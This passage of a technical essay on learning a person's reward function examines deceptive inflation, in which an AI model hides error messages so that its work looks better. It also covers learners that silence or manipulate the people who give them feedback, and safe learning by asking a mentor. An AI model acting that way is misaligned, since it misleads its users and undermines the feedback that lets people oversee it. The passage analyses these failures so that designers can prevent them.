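| Matching every policy that the answers cover | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Naming the best action only when certain, otherwise handing back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pareto regret, with the fishing cooperative on the list | 0 | 0.4 |

The derivation requires $r^*$ to be in $F$, so the donor's answers must be true and the designer's limits on everything else must be right. The floor is useful only if $v$ is high enough and a weekly average is a sensible measure of harm. The value of $v$ must also stay the same while the program runs, and any of these conditions can fail.

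### Confident wrong answers

A person who misjudges what happened can give answers that exclude her own reward function from the feasible set. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who compare two runs of an AI system but see only part of each. In their model, a person forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training treats her choice as if she had seen everything. If what happened fully determines what she sees, the system learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of how good it is, $J$.

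In one example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software and the user sees a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the second installation, either the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried. If the user considers a hidden failure unlikely, hiding errors gets the best ratings. In another example, a successful installation produces no message and a suspicious user thinks the assistant skipped it, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

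Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and prove that at least one of them occurs whenever training on such ratings goes wrong. The proof is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a policy's runs, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

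If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for the trained policy, so its $E^+$ must be higher or its $E^-$ lower. This gap would disappear if the person knew exactly which policy the system was following and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

Whether a wrong answer does more harm than silence depends on what the learner would have done without it. Suppose the donor reads a glossy report about the villages and tells the program the value of $u$ with complete confidence. She is wrong with probability $e$, whichever value is true, and the program believes her. If she had said nothing, it would have funded the food bank (A). When $u = +1$, her answer can only help, since the program loses $0.4e$ per week on average instead of 0.4. When $u = -1$, it can only hurt, since the program loses $0.2e$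 instead of nothing. If the probability of $u = +1$ is $p$, her answer does more harm than silence when

$$e > \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ she would have to be wrong two thirds of the time, but at $p = 0.1$ an error rate of 19% is enough. So when the good outcome is unlikely, having a fairly reliable witness can be worse than having none. (A program that knew $e$ and $p$ could discount her answer, so hearing it would never make the program do worse on average.) The guaranteed worth drops from 0.6 to $0.6 - 0.2e$ in every case.

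Wrong answers also do more damage when the program has many options. Suppose ten health programmes have all failed, and each has an independent 10% chance that a report has convinced the donor it worked. A program that funds whatever she rates highest has a 65% chance of finding at least one that she wrongly believes worked. If she had said nothing about any of the ten, the program would have had no wrong ratings to act on.

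One remedy is to model what the person believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes they approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball, when it was only in front of it. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could treat their approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is good.

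In the 2024 model, the person has a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real evaluator has. Lang and Forré instead describe her belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present, and they assume that worth is a weighted sum of the features. If the learner knows these beliefs, her feedback determines the worth of everything that can happen as long as the lists she believes in span the lists that can really occur. This is much like the span condition for answers in linear partial monitoring. The learner's model doesn't have to use her exact features, as long as it can represent every combination of worth and feedback that her true beliefs allow and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

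In small simulations of the two installation examples, Lang and colleagues gave a learner the simulated user's exact beliefs. This learner found the best policy in three of four cases, while the standard learner found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred worth if exact beliefs would have left no ambiguity. But the errors grow when very different reward functions would produce nearly the same feedback.

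In the donor example, this correction again leaves the program with no answer instead of a wrong one. If the program accounts for the fact that she praised the health programme because she thought its benefits had lasted, it learns that lasting benefits are worth 1.0 to her, but not whether the benefits lasted. Both columns of the table therefore remain possible, and the floor is again 0.6.

A designer who can't model the human's beliefs can instead allow for errors in her answers, which also lowers the worth those answers guarantee. If her answers about the food bank might be too high by 0.15, its guaranteed worth is 0.45, so the maximin policy hands back every decision, which is worth 0.5.

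### Limits on what nobody can answer

Even if a learner knows the person's beliefs exactly, some rewards may remain unbounded. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her feedback determines only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues point out that a reward function can assign an arbitrarily high reward to a success with suppressed messages and still fit all her feedback.

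Maximin gives an odd result here. Suppose, to simplify, that every installation succeeds, that the user thinks suppressed and visible messages are equally likely, and that a success is worth 5 on average. A success with visible messages is then worth $5 - x$ and one with suppressed messages $5 + x$, where $x$ can be any number. If the assistant suppresses messages with probability $q$, the expected worth is $5 + (2q-1)x$, which has no lower limit unless $q = 1/2$, where $x$ cancels out. The maximin policy therefore suppresses messages in half of all installations. If the designer also assumes that suppressing messages is never an improvement, so that $x$ is at most zero, then always showing them is at least as good as any other policy under every remaining reward function.

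That assumption comes from the designer and could be wrong. Suppose the true reward function differs from some member of $F$ by at most $\eta$ on every action. Each mixed action is then worth at least its worst case in $F$ minus $\eta$, so the floor becomes $v - \varepsilon - \eta$. For example, if the designer wrongly assumes that the health programme is worth at least 0.65, the program funds it every week and appears to guarantee 0.65. If $u = -1$, then $\eta$ is 0.25 and the donor gets 0.4, which equals the corrected floor.

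The designer may not foresee everything that could go wrong. For example, the health programme might drive the local doctors out of business and be worth only 0.1. That oversight would do no harm here, because the program funds the food bank anyway. An error in the designer's limits matters only if it concerns an option that the program takes, or makes an option look safe enough to take. Maximin gives some protection against such errors because it favours options whose worth depends little on the missing answers.

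The guarantee gives no protection against an overlooked possibility that affects the food bank itself, and the program's experience will not reveal the omission, because no answer bears on it. The designer can widen the range of possibilities, but each extension lowers the floor or leaves it unchanged. Deciding where to stop takes knowledge from outside the program, such as a survey of similar charities.

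### An option that is acceptable under every candidate

The floor protects the donor only if a single policy is good enough under every reward function in the set. Having a different good policy for each reward function isn't enough. In Kosoy's pair of worlds with swapped traps, for example, each world has a perfectly safe action, but that action is the trap in the other world.

A learner can flip a coin at the start to choose an action, then repeat that action forever. Its expected reward is about half the maximum in either world, and no policy guarantees more. It therefore has almost no regret against the best worst-case policy, but it also has a 50% chance of losing everything in the first round.

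A guarantee of $v$ is acceptable if $v$ is at least the lowest worth that the person would accept. A designer who knows the feasible set can calculate $v$ before deployment. If the food bank has closed and the donor wants at least 0.55 a week, no mixture of the health programme and handing the decision back can guarantee that much.

The designer can't always add a harmless option, such as switching the system off. Handing the decision back is a harmless option in the donor's case, but a surgical robot that switches itself off halfway through an operation can do harm, and so can a car that stops in the fast lane. The designer also needs to know whether inaction is harmless, and if nobody can answer that question, the new option has a poor worst case too.

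In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) think high-stakes applications should have a *mentor*, a person who almost never makes a fatal choice and whom the learner can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. They suggest that it may be better not to build an application without one.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner can have low average regret and still be almost certain to suffer a catastrophe. Suppose its total regret grows like $\sqrt T$, reaching 1,000 after a million rounds. This is an excellent result if each unit of regret means a slightly worse gift. But suppose each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the comparator is never at risk. The learner then runs an average risk of 0.1% per round, and its chance of surviving all million rounds is less than $e^{-1000}$.

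Plaut and colleagues study this second kind of payoff. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$ when the situation is $x_t$ and the learner takes action $y_t$, given that nothing has gone wrong earlier. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these numbers. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

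where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Sublinear growth is far too weak a requirement here. Plaut and colleagues want *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total goes to zero as the planned run gets longer. The learner never sees a payoff. It can only ask what the mentor would do, and it should need to ask in an ever smaller share of rounds.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Any learner whose share of questions goes to zero has a worst-case regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is certain to survive. For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action. Advice about one section gives no information about the others, and a wrong action is fatal 1 time in 40,000 on average. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions can find the correct action in at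 most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The learner can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A finite *Littlestone dimension* is enough. This is the number of mistakes a learner might be forced to make while learning a policy in the class if it always found out the correct action afterwards. A finite *VC dimension* is also enough if the situations the learner faces aren't too concentrated in a few places. This is the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination.

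Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*, which means that if the learner uses the mentor's advice about a similar situation instead of asking about the present one, the chance of survival changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a surgeon has shown the robot what to do about a 3 mm growth, the same action should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm growth.

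To limit how often the learner acts differently from the mentor, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, checks the candidates against the mentor's choices in randomly selected rounds, and follows policies that have done well. The learner also asks for help whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the proposed action, which limits how dangerous each difference can be. Multiplying the limited number of mistakes by the small danger of each gives a total that goes to zero.

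If $n$ numbers describe a situation, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, leaving out logarithms and constant factors. Over a million rounds with $n = 1$, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With $n = 10$, it gives a regret of 0.52 and 720,000 questions, so the learner asks in most rounds and still has about an even chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

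A learner can avoid catastrophe and still perform poorly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with some irreversible moves, possibly infinitely many states, and no resets. Here regret is the ordinary difference in total reward between the mentor and the learner when both start from the same state. The learner still sees no rewards. Under similar assumptions, regret and the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million rounds, this expression is about 32,000 when $n = 1$ and 530,000 when $n = 10$.

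The proof splits regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from ending up in worse states. One wrong move can leave the learner in a bad state for all the remaining rounds, so the second loss can be up to $T$ times the total chance of such a move. If that chance shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, the loss grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, which is sublinear. An ordinary sublinear bound on mistakes would be useless here, because multiplying it by $T$ would give more than the learner could lose.

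What a guarantee says about safety also depends on how it compares the learner with the mentor. Some earlier work compares them only in the states the learner reaches. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner that has fallen into a permanently bad state then gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally bad. They instead compare the learner with a mentor that follows its own path.

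Kosoy's delegative learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor's behaviour. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it has not ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If any doesn't, the learner delegates to the advisor. By assumption, the advisor never steps into a trap, so an action that passes the check is safe if the learner has not ruled out the true hypothesis.

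Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor, who needs to take the best action only occasionally, but it must know the reward function. The learner in the two papers by Plaut and his co-authors doesn't need to know the reward function, but its regret is measured only against the mentor's performance. If the donor acts as mentor and funds the health programme on a hunch, this learner will eventually fund it too, and will get 0.4 a week if the benefits fade.

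Neither approach rules out disaster in a run of realistic length. Kosoy's regret bound grows like $n^{3/4}$ over a planning horizon of $n$ rounds. At 10,000 rounds it allows a regret of 1,000 before constant factors, which is consistent with a 10% chance of losing everything at the start. The learner accepts some risk because it discards hypotheses once they become unlikely enough, and one of those might have been true. The bound also grows roughly with the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, it guarantees nothing for horizons shorter than about a trillion rounds, even if every other factor is 1.

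The theorems establish that a learner can avoid irreversible mistakes without trying them first, if somebody is always there to ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for use, because it needs a large computation over the class of policies and a perfect way to measure how similar two situations are. But the rates describe the worst case for a learner that starts with no examples, and the researchers expect that a set of recorded examples would considerably reduce the number of questions.

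### A mentor who is silent where the danger is

All these results assume that the mentor always answers, but a mentor might not answer in dangerous situations. A doctor may not recognise a rare reaction, or a driver may have no time to reply. Even if the mentor answers 99.9% of questions, the unanswered 0.1% could include all the emergencies.

Suppose one round in 1,000 falls in a region where the mentor never replies, and the learner has no evidence about which of two actions is right there. The nearest case with advice is 0.01 away and $L$ is 1, so local generalization allows the wrong action to be fatal 1% of the time. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner enters the region about 100 times. If it settles on one action for the whole region, it is certain to survive if that action is right, but survives with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, if it is wrong. Longer runs lower the chance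 of survival in the second case, whereas regret should go to zero as runs get longer. The silent region acts like a section the learner can never ask about, as in the impossibility proof.

The rule of asking in unfamiliar situations doesn't help when no reply comes, because the learner still has to act. Kosoy's assumptions also fail in this case. In her theorem, delegation is safe because the advisor takes a safe action whenever the learner delegates. If the advisor does nothing while a car approaches a bend, delegating is dangerous.

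Designers could solve the problem by restricting the learner to places where it can safely stop and wait for as long as necessary. The learner would then have to recognise a silent region before entering it, which requires advice about the region's boundary. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest studying learners that become more cautious after bad but survivable experiences, as people do about food after food poisoning. But those experiences are themselves a kind of answer, and the donor's program would not get them because it never sees how its gifts turn out.

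### Learners that lower their own benchmark

The floor also assumes that the program has no influence over which questions get answers. Suppose the program asks about the food bank so tactlessly, before learning what it is worth, that the donor refuses to discuss it again. The program is left with only a range for the food bank's worth, from 0.3 to 0.9. The guaranteed worth is then 0.3 for the food bank, 0.4 for the health programme and 0.5 for handing the decision back (C), so the benchmark drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

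If the program now hands back every decision, it has zero Rustichini regret. The food bank is still worth 0.6, so the donor loses 0.1 a week because of a conversation that doesn't count against the program. A program that already hands back every decision could eliminate its regret of 0.1 a week either by switching to the food bank or by making the food bank's value impossible to ask about, and both changes would improve its score equally.

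Regret in excess of the minimax floor has a similar flaw. A program that hands back every decision has a largest shortfall of 0.5 a week both before and after the donor stops answering. But the floor, which is the smallest achievable value of that largest shortfall, rises from 2/15 to 7/24, so the program's excess falls from about 0.37 to 0.21 even though it behaves the same way.

The obvious solution is to fix the benchmark in advance, using the questions that the donor would have answered at the start. The program is then always compared with 0.6, and its tactlessness adds 100 to its regret over 1,000 weeks. One drawback is that someone has to work out beforehand which questions she would have answered. Another is that the program will have linear regret if she goes to sea before it has asked her anything, even though it did not cause her absence.

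A fairer comparator would start in the same position as the program and choose its own questions. It would also lose contact with the donor when she goes to sea, but it wouldn't have offended her. The 2025 extension compares the learner with the mentor in this way, with each on its own path. For such a comparison, the designer would have to model how questions affect the donor's willingness to answer. A learner that doesn't know this in advance might offend her by accident, and her refusal would then be another trap.

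A program that maximises guaranteed reward has no incentive to silence her, since doing so lowers the guarantee from 0.6 to 0.5. The incentive arises only when a developer trains the program to minimise regret against a movable benchmark, or chooses among programs by that regret. But even a program without the incentive might silence her by mistake, and regret measured against a movable benchmark would not show the loss.

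A program can also influence the answers it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on what they have learned so far, and defines two conditions to prevent manipulation. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter.

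A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose the donor will eventually tell the program to use one of two reward functions. The best action under the first is worth 0.9, and the best action under the second is worth 0.5. If the program asks neutrally, she is equally likely to choose either, so it can expect 0.7. It can also buy a persuasive film that makes her choose the first, which reduces the reward by 0.1 under either function. The program buys the film because it can then take the best action under the first function and score 0.8. But taking the same action without the film would have scored 0.1 higher under both reward functions.

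A program can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose the donor is equally likely to favour the food bank or the animal sanctuary, and the program can swap the labels on her answer before recording it. The process is unriggable because each charity is still equally likely to be recorded as her favourite. Now suppose that whichever charity she favours has closed. If the program swaps the labels, the recorded favourite is always open and the program can score well, although it has reversed her answer. An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because swapping labels doesn't change which charity she favours.

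However, uninfluenceability doesn't keep the benchmark fixed. When the program offends the donor, she values the food bank as much as before, so her reward function hasn't changed, but the program can no longer learn it. If the program maximises expected reward under an uninfluenceable process, it has no reason to avoid a free answer, since it can always ignore what it hears. A developer who scores the program by Rustichini regret still needs to fix the benchmark separately.

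Both conditions require a great deal of work in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of an agent that learns by asking a parent, where someone must first define "asking" and "parent". The designer of the donor's program would likewise have to define her answer precisely enough to exclude a forged reply or one that the program pressured her into giving. The paper suggests looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change while the agent is running.
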